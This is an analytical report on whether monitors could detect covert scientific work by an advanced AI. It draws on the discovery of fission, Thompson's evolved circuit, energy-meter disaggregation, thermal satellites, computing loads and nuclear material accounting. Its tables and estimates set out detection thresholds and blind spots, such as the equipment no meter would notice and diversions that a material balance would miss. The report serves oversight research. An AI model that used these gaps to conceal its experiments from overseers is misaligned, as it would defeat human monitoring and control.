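*Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation* (Hahn and Strassmann, 1939) describes irradiating uranium for between six minutes and four days, then dissolving it and separating out barium salts. Three new radioactive substances came out with the barium, with half-lives of about 14 minutes, 86 minutes and 10 to 12 days. Chemically, they could only be radium or barium. Hahn and Strassmann had assumed they were radium, because its nucleus is only a little lighter than uranium's and nobody expected a nucleus to break in half.

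To check, Hahn and Strassmann crystallized the salts in stages, which concentrates radium in the first crystals but leaves barium evenly spread. *Proof of the Formation of Active Isotopes of Barium from Uranium* (Hahn and Strassmann, 1939) reports one run in which they irradiated about 15 grams of uranium for 12 hours and mixed in a known isotope of radium for comparison. The known radium was six times as concentrated in the first batch of crystals as in the third. The concentration of the new substance varied by only about 10 per cent, so it had to be barium. A barium atom is about 98 mass units lighter than a uranium atom, whereas earlier experiments of this kind had produced elements within one or two units of uranium, according to Atomic Archive's *Years of Preliminary Research*.

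The Deutsches Museum in Munich displays the original equipment on a wooden table. This makes the work look slightly smaller than it was, because the equipment originally stood in three rooms, for irradiation, measurement and chemistry (Brew 2006, photograph caption in *Nuclear Fission Experimental Apparatus 1938*). The January paper thanks two assistants.

A monitor in 1938 would have found it even harder to recognize the discovery than to detect such a small experiment. Hahn later recalled that he and his colleague Lise Meitner had taken up this line of work because of Enrico Fermi's uranium experiments of 1934. A group in Paris was irradiating uranium as well. Deliveries, electricity use and staffing would have looked the same in the month of the discovery as in any other month of the research, but two chemists noticed how evenly a faint radioactivity was spread among some crystals. A model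 that tracked every gram of uranium in Berlin would have represented the experiment without showing that it had revealed new physics.

Isolating graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, took even less material. Physicists had presumed that such a sheet could not exist on its own. In 2004, Novoselov, Geim and colleagues reported in *Electric Field Effect in Atomically Thin Carbon Films* that they had made some by repeatedly peeling graphite, famously with ordinary adhesive tape. The thinnest films were up to 10 micrometres across. This report estimates from graphene's density that a single layer of that size weighs less than a tenth of a picogram, or 10⁻¹³ grams.

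But the tape only produced the flakes. To learn how the flakes conduct electricity, Novoselov and colleagues made them into more than 60 small devices on silicon, examined them with atomic force and electron microscopes, cooled them to within a few degrees of absolute zero and put them in strong magnetic fields. That equipment is much larger than a roll of tape, but it is standard in a solid-state physics laboratory, so a monitor would have learned little from finding it in one.

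### Questions that still need a large machine

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is at the other extreme. CERN used 1,290 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and the LHC accounts for some 55 per cent of that, or about 710 gigawatt-hours. According to CERN's *electrical power* page, the laboratory's peak demand is around 180 megawatts, half the capacity of a nearby hydroelectric station. The gravity experiment would have used 250 kilowatt-hours if it drew the guessed 500 W for three weeks. The LHC uses nearly three million times as much in a year.

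Two protons colliding in the LHC have only about 2 microjoules between them, so the energy of each collision doesn't explain the difference. But that energy has to be in one pair of particles, because a heavy particle appears only when a single collision has enough energy to create it. CERN needs a long ring of very cold magnets to give a proton that much energy. The interesting collisions are also rare, so the machine has to produce a great many collisions in total.

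Fission needed no accelerator because the uranium nucleus already held the energy, and even a slow neutron could release it. Whether an experiment has to be large therefore depends on how much energy the experimenters must supply, which may have little to do with how much comes out. A small experiment can be very important if the material already stores the energy.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

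Hahn and Strassmann knew afterwards what they had found. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996), from the University of Sussex, describes a search that used physics in a way no one worked out.

Adrian Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a user can rewire by loading a string of bits. He confined the search to a 10-by-10 corner of cells, whose configuration took 1,800 bits. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 for the other. A clock or a few outside components could have timed the waves and made this trivial, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to distinguish, and many people thought the task was impossible.

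The search used a genetic algorithm that began with 50 random strings of bits. A desktop computer loaded each string into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two tones. The best string went unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from parents chosen by rank. The parents often swapped sections, and each new string had an average of 2.7 random changes.

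At the start, the best circuit put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best one mostly copied its input, and by generation 650 it had begun to respond differently to the two tones. Around generation 2,550 the output had waveforms that Thompson says would look "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. The behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around 4,100. Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000, which took about 250,000 tests of five seconds each. That is 14 and a half days, which fits the two to three weeks he reports. He was busy with another project, so the experiment took none of his time.

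Thompson then tested which cells mattered by fixing the output of one cell after another at a constant value and keeping it fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. Some of those 32 had no connected path by which they could affect the circuit's output. One cell's output went nowhere, yet fixing it badly damaged the circuit's performance. He suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

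The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree temperature range the chip had experienced during the search. It began to fail when he warmed it to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. When he loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip, the former best circuit scored about 7 per cent worse. Another member of the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored full performance.

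Engineers usually model such a chip with a coarse-graining that gives each cell the value 0 or 1 and lets a cell affect only the cells wired to it. The model leaves out intermediate voltages and any influence through the power supply, and Thompson's search exploited some of what it leaves out. The physics was already known, but Thompson points out that designing the circuit on paper would have required equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it, which is impractical.

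This counts against the first premise, that exploiting unmodelled physics takes knowledge that nobody yet has. Here the physics was exploited before anyone understood it in detail, and nobody ever has. It is also a small working example of an idea from the debate about nanomachines, a design that does its own experimenting. A coarse model of the building would have shown only a desktop computer switched on for a few weeks.

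It is hard to say how far this extends to other physics. The search succeeded because its score rewarded very small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, failed. A blind search has nothing to guide it towards an effect that can't be detected until every condition is right. Thompson could also run 250,000 trials because no configuration could damage the chip, and few laboratories have equipment that is so hard to damage.

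### Does miniaturization reduce the total?

Thompson needed a quarter of a million tests, so the size of one experiment says little about how visible a research project is. A programme of experiments is a series with one aim, together with the equipment it shares. For each quantity that the model tracks, its footprint can be written as

F = F₀ + N × m + S

F₀ is the fixed equipment, which, as before, includes only equipment that would not otherwise have been there. N is the number of experiments, and m is the footprint added by one more. S is the scale-up, meaning whatever else it takes to make the finding usable.

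If Thompson's computer and chip drew 100 W, each test used 500 J, and 250,000 tests used 35 kilowatt-hours. F₀ was a circuit card, plus the computer if he wouldn't have had one anyway. S was zero, since the finished circuit was already running on the chip.

Miniaturization lowers m. Whether it lowers F depends on what the experimenters do with the saving. Science in the Classroom's *High-throughput screening of drug leads*, an annotated version of a 2015 paper by Santanilla, Dreher and colleagues, gives figures from drug chemistry. The researchers used compounds from the drug company Merck, where chemists often had only a few milligrams of a promising compound and could spare little of it to find out which conditions would join it to another molecule. Of 2,149 attempts at one common type of joining reaction, 55 per cent had produced nothing.

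Tiny drops were hard to work with because solvents evaporate, solids clog the equipment, and a drop is hard to stir. The team therefore redesigned the chemistry to run at room temperature in dimethyl sulfoxide, a solvent that hardly evaporates, so that a robot made for biology laboratories could dispense it. They first tried 96 combinations of catalyst and base in small glass vials, then repeated them in a plastic plate with 25 times less material, and the same combinations worked. Next they used all 1,536 wells of the plate to test 16 reaction partners under all 96 conditions. Finally, they repeated the best conditions for each partner on a scale large enough to isolate the product. The totals in the table are this report's own calculations from the team's figures.

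| Step | Reactions | Starting compound in each (micromoles) | Total (micromoles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass vials | 96 | 2.5 | 240 |
| Plastic plate, same 96 conditions | 96 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Plastic plate, all wells filled | 1,536 | 0.1 | 154 |
| Best conditions for each partner, repeated at scale | 16 | 320 | 5,120 |

The chemists cut the amount per reaction by a factor of 25 but ran 16 times as many reactions, so the total fell only from 240 to 154 micromoles. The 16 larger reactions then used 33 times as much of the compound as the whole screen.

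The same thing happened when the researchers moved on to valuable compounds. They took 32 combinations that had failed and tried each under 48 conditions, using 0.02 milligrams per reaction and about 31 milligrams for the full plate. The screen found 21 combinations that worked. Repeating those at 25 milligrams each took about 525 milligrams, 17 times as much as the screen. Monitors that track chemicals by weight will therefore detect the repeat reactions much more easily than the screen.

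Enzyme researchers have run much smaller experiments. *Ultrahigh-throughput screening in drop-based microfluidics for directed evolution* (Agresti, 2010) reports a screen of about 100 million enzyme reactions in 10 hours, using less than 150 microlitres of reagent. That is no more than 1.5 picolitres per reaction and almost 2,800 reactions a second. The screen was 1,000 times as fast as the best robotic systems of the day and cost a millionth as much.

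*Reshaping of a Glycoside Hydrolase Active Site through Expression-Compensated Droplet-Based Microfluidic Screening* reports that droplets this small reduce reagent consumption more than a million-fold compared with plates, and that many plate screens test only hundreds or thousands of enzyme variants in a round. At 1.5 microlitres per well, a plate screen of 1,000 variants would use 1.5 millilitres, ten times as much as the droplet screen of 100 million variants. A plate screen of 100 variants would use 150 microlitres, about the same as the droplet screen. Switching to droplets therefore reduces total reagent use by a factor of ten or not at all, depending on the plate screen being replaced, while increasing the number of tests at least 100,000-fold.

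CERN's plans show the same pattern for very large experiments. It expects its upgraded collider to deliver four times as many collisions per unit of electricity and ten times as much data over its lifetime as the original design. CERN is also allowing its annual electricity use to rise by 14 per cent.

These figures suggest that miniaturization doesn't make research programmes vanish, because people use the savings to find out more. That is only mildly reassuring. Each gram or kilowatt-hour now yields far more knowledge, so a threshold based on how much material a discovery used to take will go out of date. Someone with a narrow aim could also use less material to do the same work, as the chemists did for one step when they repeated 96 reactions with a twenty-fifth of the original amount.

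Automated laboratories affect the other terms in the formula. PoLARIS, a system from North Carolina State University and Brown University, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanocrystals brighter, according to a 2026 Asharq Al-Awsat newspaper report, *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*. The reactions happen in small droplets flowing through the apparatus. The system measures the light each product gives off, and an algorithm uses the result to choose the next recipe. Good choices reduce N because the system can skip recipes that look unpromising given earlier results.

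Adapting an automated laboratory to a new kind of experiment has usually taken specialist engineers. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) presents an AI system that does much of this work. Given a scientific goal and the equipment already in the room, the system plans the layout, builds a simulation of the laboratory, develops any missing robot skills and tests them. In the demonstration, it made cadmium sulfide quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals. The run had 96 wells and 19 robotic stages, and lasted eight hours at 60 °C. Researchers set the goals and approved the plans.

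This lowers F₀ in skilled labour, which a model of energy and materials may not track. F₀ could well rise in electricity and purchases, since a robot arm needs power for movements that a chemist makes by hand. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that some of these laboratories also run around the clock. The rest of a building usually uses less power at night, so a meter picks up the extra load more easily.

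### From discovery to use

The last term, S, can be larger than all the others combined, and fission is the standard example. *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment* (Frisch, 1939) gave the energy released when a uranium nucleus splits as about 200 million electronvolts, or 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ J. This is huge for a single nucleus, but lighting a 100 W lamp would take about 3 trillion fissions a second. Even at a million fissions a second, which is a generous guess, Hahn and Strassmann's sample would have produced only 32 microwatts.

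Closing that gap required a chain reaction, in which neutrons from each fission cause more fissions. A small lump of uranium cannot sustain one because too many neutrons escape through the surface. Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction in December 1942, four years after the discovery, in a pile containing many tonnes of uranium and graphite. Hahn distinguished this event from the discovery, writing that he had no right to commemorate the day Fermi's reactor started because that was when people proved they could put nuclear energy to use.

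In this case a coarse model could have missed the discovery and still been useful. The scale-up took years, needed tonnes of unusual material, and was itself a series of experiments, so monitors could have noticed it while the experimenters were still learning. The third and fourth premises seem much more plausible for the pile in Chicago than for the bench in Berlin, where they fail.

Fission had a large S because a chain reaction has a minimum size and its users wanted energy in bulk. Other discoveries offer no such second chance. Novoselov and colleagues reported working transistors in the same paper that announced graphene, and each transistor's channel weighed almost nothing. Thompson's circuit worked as soon as the search found it.

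Self-replicating machines, if anyone built them, would scale themselves up. If they started from one picogram and doubled in mass every day, they would reach a gram after 40 days, a kilogram after 50 and a tonne after 60. A thousandfold improvement in sensitivity, from a kilogram to a gram, would let monitors detect them ten days earlier.

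## Energy, heat and computation

Nearly every instrument draws electricity, which utilities already meter, so power is an obvious quantity for a world model to track. The instrument turns that electricity into heat, which satellites can photograph, and a computer usually runs the experiment and analyses the results. Monitors could look for an experiment through its power use, its heat or its computation.

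### Finding one appliance in the total load

Someone who can read only a building's main electricity meter can learn something about the equipment inside. When a kettle is switched on, the total load jumps by 2 or 3 kilowatts (kW), then drops again a few minutes later. A program can detect such jumps, match their size and shape to known appliances and add up the energy each appliance used. Engineers call this non-intrusive load monitoring because it doesn't require a sensor on each device.

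The method works best when the meter samples quickly. One widely used data set comes from a house where the meter recorded current and voltage 12,000 times a second. Its makers counted any change of more than 30 watts (W) that lasted at least five seconds as an event. *Event Detection for Non-intrusive Load Monitoring using Tukey's Fences* (Kaddour, Lehsaini and Bouchachia, 2024) presents an algorithm that detects these events with 99 per cent accuracy. *Adaptive Event Detection for Representative Load Signature Extraction* (2021) used readings taken 20 times a second in a house, a laboratory and an office. Its threshold started at 15 W and, when the load fluctuated heavily, rose to about 21 W, which is still less than most laptop chargers draw.

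Detecting a change is easier than identifying its cause. The data set recorded at 12,000 samples a second covers about 50 appliances and lists 2,335 events from known sources and 2,482 from unknown ones. Events from an unfamiliar instrument would have been listed under unknown sources.

Slower meters and unfamiliar buildings make the errors much worse. *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning* (Ombiro, 2026) tested programs that used readings taken about every eight seconds in 20 British homes to classify each of five appliances as on or off. Programs were graded by F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of "on" classifications that are right) with recall (the share of actual "on" readings that the program detects). The best programs averaged 0.548 when trained on data from the same homes and 0.447 in homes they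 had not seen. Even in familiar homes, the best program for kettles detected only 45 per cent of the readings taken while a kettle was on, although a kettle draws about 2.7 kW. A small neural network did little better in unseen homes, scoring between 0.450 and 0.496.

Other papers report higher scores on easier tasks. *Lightweight Low-Frequency Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Karhunen-Loève Feature Distillation* (2026) reports scores of 69 to 96 per cent in unfamiliar homes, but the "total" in that test was the sum of the four or five target appliances, so the program did not have to separate them from other equipment.

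Accuracy can also mislead. Two of Ombiro's programs were 99.6 per cent accurate even though they never detected a microwave, because the microwaves were nearly always off. A program that watched for rare experiments could be even more accurate by never raising an alarm.

Most utilities take readings far less often than every eight seconds. Irish smart meters store one total per half hour. In *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data*, Nanjundamurthy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to divide such totals into nine categories. They could detect car charging and electric water heating directly, but for lights, fridges and other small loads they relied on a questionnaire about what the household owned. In their calibration home, they compared the results with the energy supplier's estimates. The meter data added very little to the questionnaire: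 the average error in a category's share of consumption was 18.1 percentage points with the meter data alone, 3.3 with the questionnaire alone and 3.2 with both.

The program identifies water heaters by a sustained draw of 2.3 to 3.8 kW, so it would presumably mistake a laboratory furnace drawing 3 kW for one. At this resolution, a declared list of equipment is more useful than the meter, but only if people fill it in honestly. Even an honest list doesn't show how much people use each item, and the questionnaire method overestimated the energy use of one rarely used washing machine ninefold.

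A laboratory building is probably harder to analyse than a home. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of High-Frequency Load Disaggregation*, Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues (2026) measured what fraction of the uncertainty about each of eight household appliances the total load removes. The fraction was high for a hair dryer and a water heater and low for an iron. A program's estimates of an appliance's power tended to have larger errors when the fraction was lower (rank correlation −0.81).

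Appliances can also mask one another. For a lamp and a laptop charger, allowing for one removed 91 per cent of the information about the other, but the reverse removed only 8 per cent. Rodrigues and colleagues add that load monitoring performs much worse in commercial buildings, which have many devices, a constant background load and small changes that could have several causes. Laboratories share these features. *Real Time NILM Based Power Monitoring of Identical Induction Motors* (2026) notes that programs also confuse devices whose loads are nearly identical. If a laboratory already has ten vacuum pumps, an eleventh will be hard to identify from the main meter.

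In *A Blind Source Separation Framework to Monitor Sectoral Power Demand*, Koechlin, Bovera and colleagues (2025) found only two earlier attempts to separate loads at a scale larger than a single building. Their own method needed annual figures for each sector to divide Italy's hourly national load into homes, services and industry. It cannot pick out an individual factory, let alone a laboratory.

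### What laboratory equipment draws

The table gives an original calculation of how long each piece of equipment would have to run before monitors could detect it at 5 per cent error rates. The power figures are typical round numbers. The building is the earlier example, whose hourly load varies by 2 kW, and the district has 1,000 such buildings with a correlation of 0.01 between any two. The room has its own fast meter, with the 30 W threshold described above.

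| Equipment | Power | Room | Building | District |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small laser and its power supply | 20 W | below the threshold | 12 years | 136,000 years |
| Vacuum pump | 500 W | seconds | 7 days | 217 years |
| Tube furnace | 3 kW | seconds | 5 hours | 6 years |
| Cryostat with a mechanical cooler | 10 kW | seconds | 1 hour | 198 days |

These times are optimistic because they assume that the equipment runs steadily, the baseline is known and the readings are independent. Even so, only the furnace and the cryostat can be detected quickly at the level of a building, and nothing in the table can be detected quickly at the level of a district.

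Ordinary laboratory equipment is undetectable on a national grid. If the grid carries 35 gigawatts on average and its operator's hourly forecasts are off by 1 per cent, the cryostat would have to run for about 1.5 million years to be detected. CERN, drawing its peak of 180 megawatts, would be detectable in less than two days.

The cryostat's place in the table also depends on how it stays cold. One that uses liquid helium from a supplier needs no large compressor on site, so much of its footprint shows up in delivery records instead of on the electricity meter.

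### Heat seen from orbit

Thermal satellites measure the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. The sharpest commercial thermal images come from HotSat-2, owned by the British company SatVu. It began commercial operations on 29 June 2026 with pixels 3.5 metres across, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). For its predecessor, HotSat-1, the European Space Agency lists a sensitivity better than 2 kelvin and a return visit every one to two days at a latitude of 40 degrees. Daily visits require pointing the camera sideways, which stretches the pixels to as much as 6.8 metres.

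HotSat-1 could take 200 scenes a day, each covering 4.5 by 3.5 kilometres. The total was about 3,150 square kilometres, or twice the area of Greater London, so its operator had to choose which places to image. Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* reports that SatVu plans ten satellites, which could visit a site up to 20 times a day. The German company constellr launched two thermal satellites in 2025 and planned a third for the third quarter of 2026, so that it could image chosen areas more than once a day, according to ESA's *constellr Overview*.

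Systems that cover wider areas have coarser pixels. The Landsat 8 and 9 satellites have 100-metre thermal pixels and together pass over the same place every eight days, as *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026) explains. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) describes nine OroraTech satellites that pass over fire-prone regions about twice a day with 200-metre pixels. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, can take images much more often, but their pixels are 2 to 3 kilometres across.

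An original estimate converts these pixel sizes into power. In a light wind, an outdoor surface loses roughly 15 W per square metre for every degree it is warmer than its surroundings. To warm a whole pixel by 2 K therefore takes:

- about 370 W for a 3.5-metre pixel
- 300 kW for a 100-metre pixel
- 1.2 MW for a 200-metre pixel
- about 190 MW for a 2.5-kilometre pixel, slightly more than CERN's peak demand.

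By the first figure, a 500 W vacuum pump would be detectable only if all its heat escaped through one small patch of roof. In a real building the heat spreads out, and ventilation carries much of it away. If the cryostat's 10 kW left evenly through a roof of 1,200 square metres, the roof would warm by about 0.6 K, well below the 2 K limit. At noon, sunlight can deliver 12 kW to a single 3.5-metre pixel, so night images are better.

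Averaging many pixels would reduce the camera's noise but would not remove the differences between roofs. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) warns that each image captures a single moment, that a pixel mixes surfaces at different temperatures, and that the measured temperature depends on the viewing angle. An analyst may therefore mistake a change in viewing angle for a change in temperature.

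The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026) quotes SatVu's chief executive as saying the company can see a vehicle where Landsat sees a building. This fairly describes the pixel sizes. The headline overstates what the satellite can do, because infrared radiation does not pass through an ordinary roof. The camera records the temperature of the outer surface, and an analyst has to infer what is warming it.

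SatVu's published successes involve heat sources much larger than a laboratory bench. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) shows two refineries and a gas plant. The company imaged one refinery, in Cuba, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. The National also describes images of North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site that showed increased activity as river water cooled the reactors. Thermal imaging could therefore help detect a scale-up like the one that followed the discovery of fission.

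### The computing that runs an experiment

Suppose running an experiment and analysing its data takes 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. A processor that sustains 10¹³ operations a second needs 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. If it draws 300 W, it uses 30 megajoules, or about 8 kilowatt-hours. The assumed number of operations is generous, since it would allow about 3 billion for every reading on one channel of the experiment that weighed gold spheres by their gravity.

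The smallest steady extra load that the example building's monitors could detect in 28 hourly readings is about 1.2 kW, four times what the processor draws. Better hardware would make the calculation even harder to detect. If the calculation can tolerate low precision, an AI chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second at 1 kW finishes it in 17 minutes and uses 0.3 kWh.

In 0.3 seconds, a data centre drawing 100 MW uses as much energy as the original calculation. In 30 days, at the efficiency of the 300 W processor, it could perform nearly 9 × 10²⁴ operations, almost nine million times as many as the experiment needs. Outside observers can track a site of that size because it needs large buildings, cooling equipment, planning permission and a grid connection, which leave public traces. But tracking the site does not reveal what each customer computes. If the experimenters rented one processor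 there, it would account for three millionths of the load.

A model that tracks large data centres will register the training of a large AI system but not the analysis of an ordinary experiment. A computing threshold low enough to include that analysis would also include many video games.

### Choosing better experiments

Computing can also reduce laboratory work, either by choosing more informative experiments or by calculating results that would otherwise need measuring. AI systems can already choose some of these experiments.

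In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could work out the laws of motion in 22 simulated worlds with invented physics, such as forces that change over time, hidden particles or extra dimensions. In each round, the AI model chooses where to place test particles, how fast they start and when to measure them, and a simulator returns their paths with added noise. At the end, the AI model submits an explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. To pass, the program must have an error below 10 per cent, and the explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1 when another AI model marks it against an expert's rubric.

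The best of the 11 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, solved half the worlds at least once in five attempts and 26 per cent on a single attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 36 per cent in five attempts and 22 per cent in one. Newer models have since replaced both.

Wiemann and colleagues also placed the particles at random in some runs, to see how much the choice of experiment mattered. Both leading models did better when they chose the placements themselves. Claude improved steadily with more rounds, while GPT-5.5's pass rate hardly changed after the fourth. Open-source models did about as well with random experiments as with their own.

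The leading models failed mainly because they experimented too little. In one world the force varied over time, and the model did not detect this because it had measured at too few points in time. An experimenter who runs fewer trials to save material or avoid attention takes the same risk.

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system designed to need few experiments. It starts with several candidate laws, fits each to the data so far, and gives more weight to those that fit well without being too complicated. Then it looks for the experiment for which the candidates' predictions differ most. If even the best candidate predicts badly, a language model proposes new ones.

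The system approximately maximizes I(M; Y), the information that the result Y is expected to give about which law M is correct. If two laws are equally likely, an experiment gives no information when both predict the same result, and one bit when the results possible under one law are impossible under the other. Telling 1,000 equally likely laws apart takes about ten bits, so it takes at least ten experiments if each has only two possible results.

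Murphy tested the system on three sets of simulated problems. In the first, the rate of a chemical reaction depended on seven inputs, including temperature, acidity and the amount of enzyme. The system used 25 experiments and chose 22 of them itself. Testing every combination of just three values for each input would take 2,187 experiments. The system used six experiments for each simulated diabetes patient and ten for each simulated nerve cell. On all three sets, it predicted new conditions better than the main alternatives given the same number of experiments.

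After 15 experiments on one reaction, Murphy's system had found a good law, while a rival system proposed a formula that raised temperature to the power of 25.8. Murphy's system still makes mistakes, and it failed on another reaction where the rival passed.

In the earlier formula for a programme's footprint, F = F₀ + N × m + S, choosing experiments well reduces their number, N, but not F₀ or S. If the work needs a cryostat, the experimenters have to obtain one whether they plan ten measurements or ten thousand. Choosing well can take little computing. Murphy fitted the candidate laws on a laptop or sometimes on rented processors, and called a language model only to propose new laws.

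### Calculating the result instead

To replace an experiment completely, a calculation has to predict its result. The plan that Kolly and Segerie described required modelling "only" quantum chemistry and the levels above it. In the 2023 discussion under their essay, a reader with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulation objected to "only", saying that such simulations could not reliably predict whether a material would be a superconductor. Even estimating how quantum mechanics affects the motion of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre across took days on hundreds of processor cores.

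By this report's own calculation, if 300 cores draw 10 W each for five days, they use 360 kWh. With many standard methods, the energy needed grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms. A cube ten nanometres across, still far smaller than a bacterium, has 1,000 times as many atoms, so simulating it would take about a billion times as much energy. That is 360 terawatt-hours, more electricity than Italy uses in a year.

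Another participant replied that a superintelligence would build a specialized tool for quantum chemistry, like AlphaFold for proteins, rather than tackle the problem directly. Researchers have since made substantial progress on such tools. They train a neural network on the results of many small quantum calculations, and the network then predicts the forces between atoms thousands of times faster. Its computing time grows only about in proportion to the number of atoms, so researchers can simulate much larger samples.

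Training data can take a lot of energy to produce. In 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, which contains more than 100 million quantum calculations and took about six billion core-hours to compute. At 10 W per core, that is 60 gigawatt-hours, or about 5 per cent of what CERN uses in a year. But other researchers can download the results, and a network trained on them can run on a single graphics processor.

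Training a network on calculations addresses much of the objection about computation but less of the objection about accuracy, because the network inherits the calculations' errors. The calculations in Open Molecules 2025 use density functional theory, an approximation that is unreliable for many materials whose electrons interact strongly, including some superconductors. People still have to make and measure samples of those materials.

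The quantum chemist found this somewhat reassuring, arguing that if nobody can simulate such materials well, no superintelligence should be able to devise anything too wild for people to check. Thompson's evolved circuit is a counterexample on a small scale. His search tested every candidate on a real chip, so it could find a working design that he could not calculate.

### When less laboratory work means more computing

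Simulating Thompson's tests would take about 30 times as much energy as running them. These figures are also original estimates. His 250,000 tests used about 35 kWh. A simulation that follows each five-second test in one-nanosecond steps needs 5 billion steps per test. If each step takes 100,000 operations, which is a guess for the transistors in 100 cells, the whole search takes 1.25 × 10²⁰ operations. The 300 W processor would take about 145 days to run them and use about 1,000 kWh.

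In this case the substitution would make the project easier to detect. Under ideal conditions, monitors of the example building would miss a two-week experiment at 100 W but would detect 300 W over 145 days. The simulation also might not work, because an ordinary circuit model leaves out some of the physics the circuit seems to have used.

The trade-off disappears when the calculation takes little computing, as it does when a laptop can choose the next measurement. It also disappears when someone else has already done most of the computing. A chemist who downloads a trained network avoids that computing as well as the laboratory work, and the 60 gigawatt-hours appear in another organization's records for an earlier year. A monitor who expects a large computation in place of every missing experiment will overlook such cases.

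Calculation cannot replace experiments for physics that nobody has discovered. The simulator in DiscoverPhysics could return informative results only because Wiemann and colleagues had written the hidden laws into it. No one can do that with an undiscovered law, except by guessing it. Computation can generate guesses and identify the measurements that would best distinguish them, but someone still has to make those measurements on real apparatus.

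## Materials and trace releases

Monitors can look for the material an experiment uses by keeping accounts and checking whether any has gone missing, or by searching for the tiny amounts that escape when people handle it. Nuclear inspectors do both. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013) calls accounting the only safeguards system whose benefits are routinely quantified, so accounting is a good source for estimates of how much material can go missing unnoticed.

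### How a nuclear balance works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian work to weapons. At each plant that handles such material, the operator periodically measures everything on site and compares the total with the books. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA (2022) defines the difference as material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

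PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock at the end. A plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg should have 120 kg left. If the operator finds 119 kg, the MUF is 1 kg.

When the material comes in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and anything else means that someone has made a mistake or taken something. For powders and liquids, every weighing and chemical analysis has some error, and material sticks to the inside of pipes, so the MUF is rarely zero even when nobody has taken anything. The operator therefore calculates the standard error of the MUF, σ(MUF), by combining the errors of all the measurements. The IAEA expects this to be about 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant, 1 per cent at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and 25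 per cent at a store of mixed waste.

Whether an error of that size matters depends on how much material would be dangerous. The IAEA uses the term "significant quantity" for the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The current values, which allow for losses during processing, are 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, the value is 75 kg of uranium-235, which corresponds to 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

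### A balance for a large plant

*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* (Lyman 2005) applies these numbers to the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan. Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, is a critic of the industry, but the calculation comes from an earlier paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and uses the IAEA's own error estimate. The figures imply that about 7,500 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant each year.

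1. An error of 1 per cent on 7,500 kg gives a σ(MUF) of about 75 kg.
2. Multiplying by 3.29, as before for error rates of 5 per cent, gives a smallest detectable loss of 246 kg.
3. Dividing by 8 kg gives more than 30 significant quantities.

Removing one significant quantity during the year would shift the material balance by about a tenth of its standard error. By this report's own calculation, that would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

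The percentage error stays roughly constant as a plant grows, so the smallest detectable loss in kilograms grows with throughput. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (2017), by Bonner, Burr and colleagues, most of whom worked at the IAEA, makes the same point with more favourable numbers. If a plant handles 100 significant quantities a year with an error of 0.5 per cent, σ(MUF) is half a significant quantity. It would have to be below about 0.3 of a significant quantity for the loss of one to be reliably detectable.

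By the same arithmetic, smaller losses can be detected in small laboratories. A laboratory that handled 10 grams of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent could detect the loss of a third of a gram. But that requires separate accounts for the laboratory, and small amounts are often not fully accounted for. The IAEA can exempt nuclear material up to certain limits if a state asks, and also gram quantities used as sensing components in instruments.

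A balance also registers only missing material. If an experimenter irradiates a sample, learns something from it and puts it back on the shelf, the recorded weight may hardly change.

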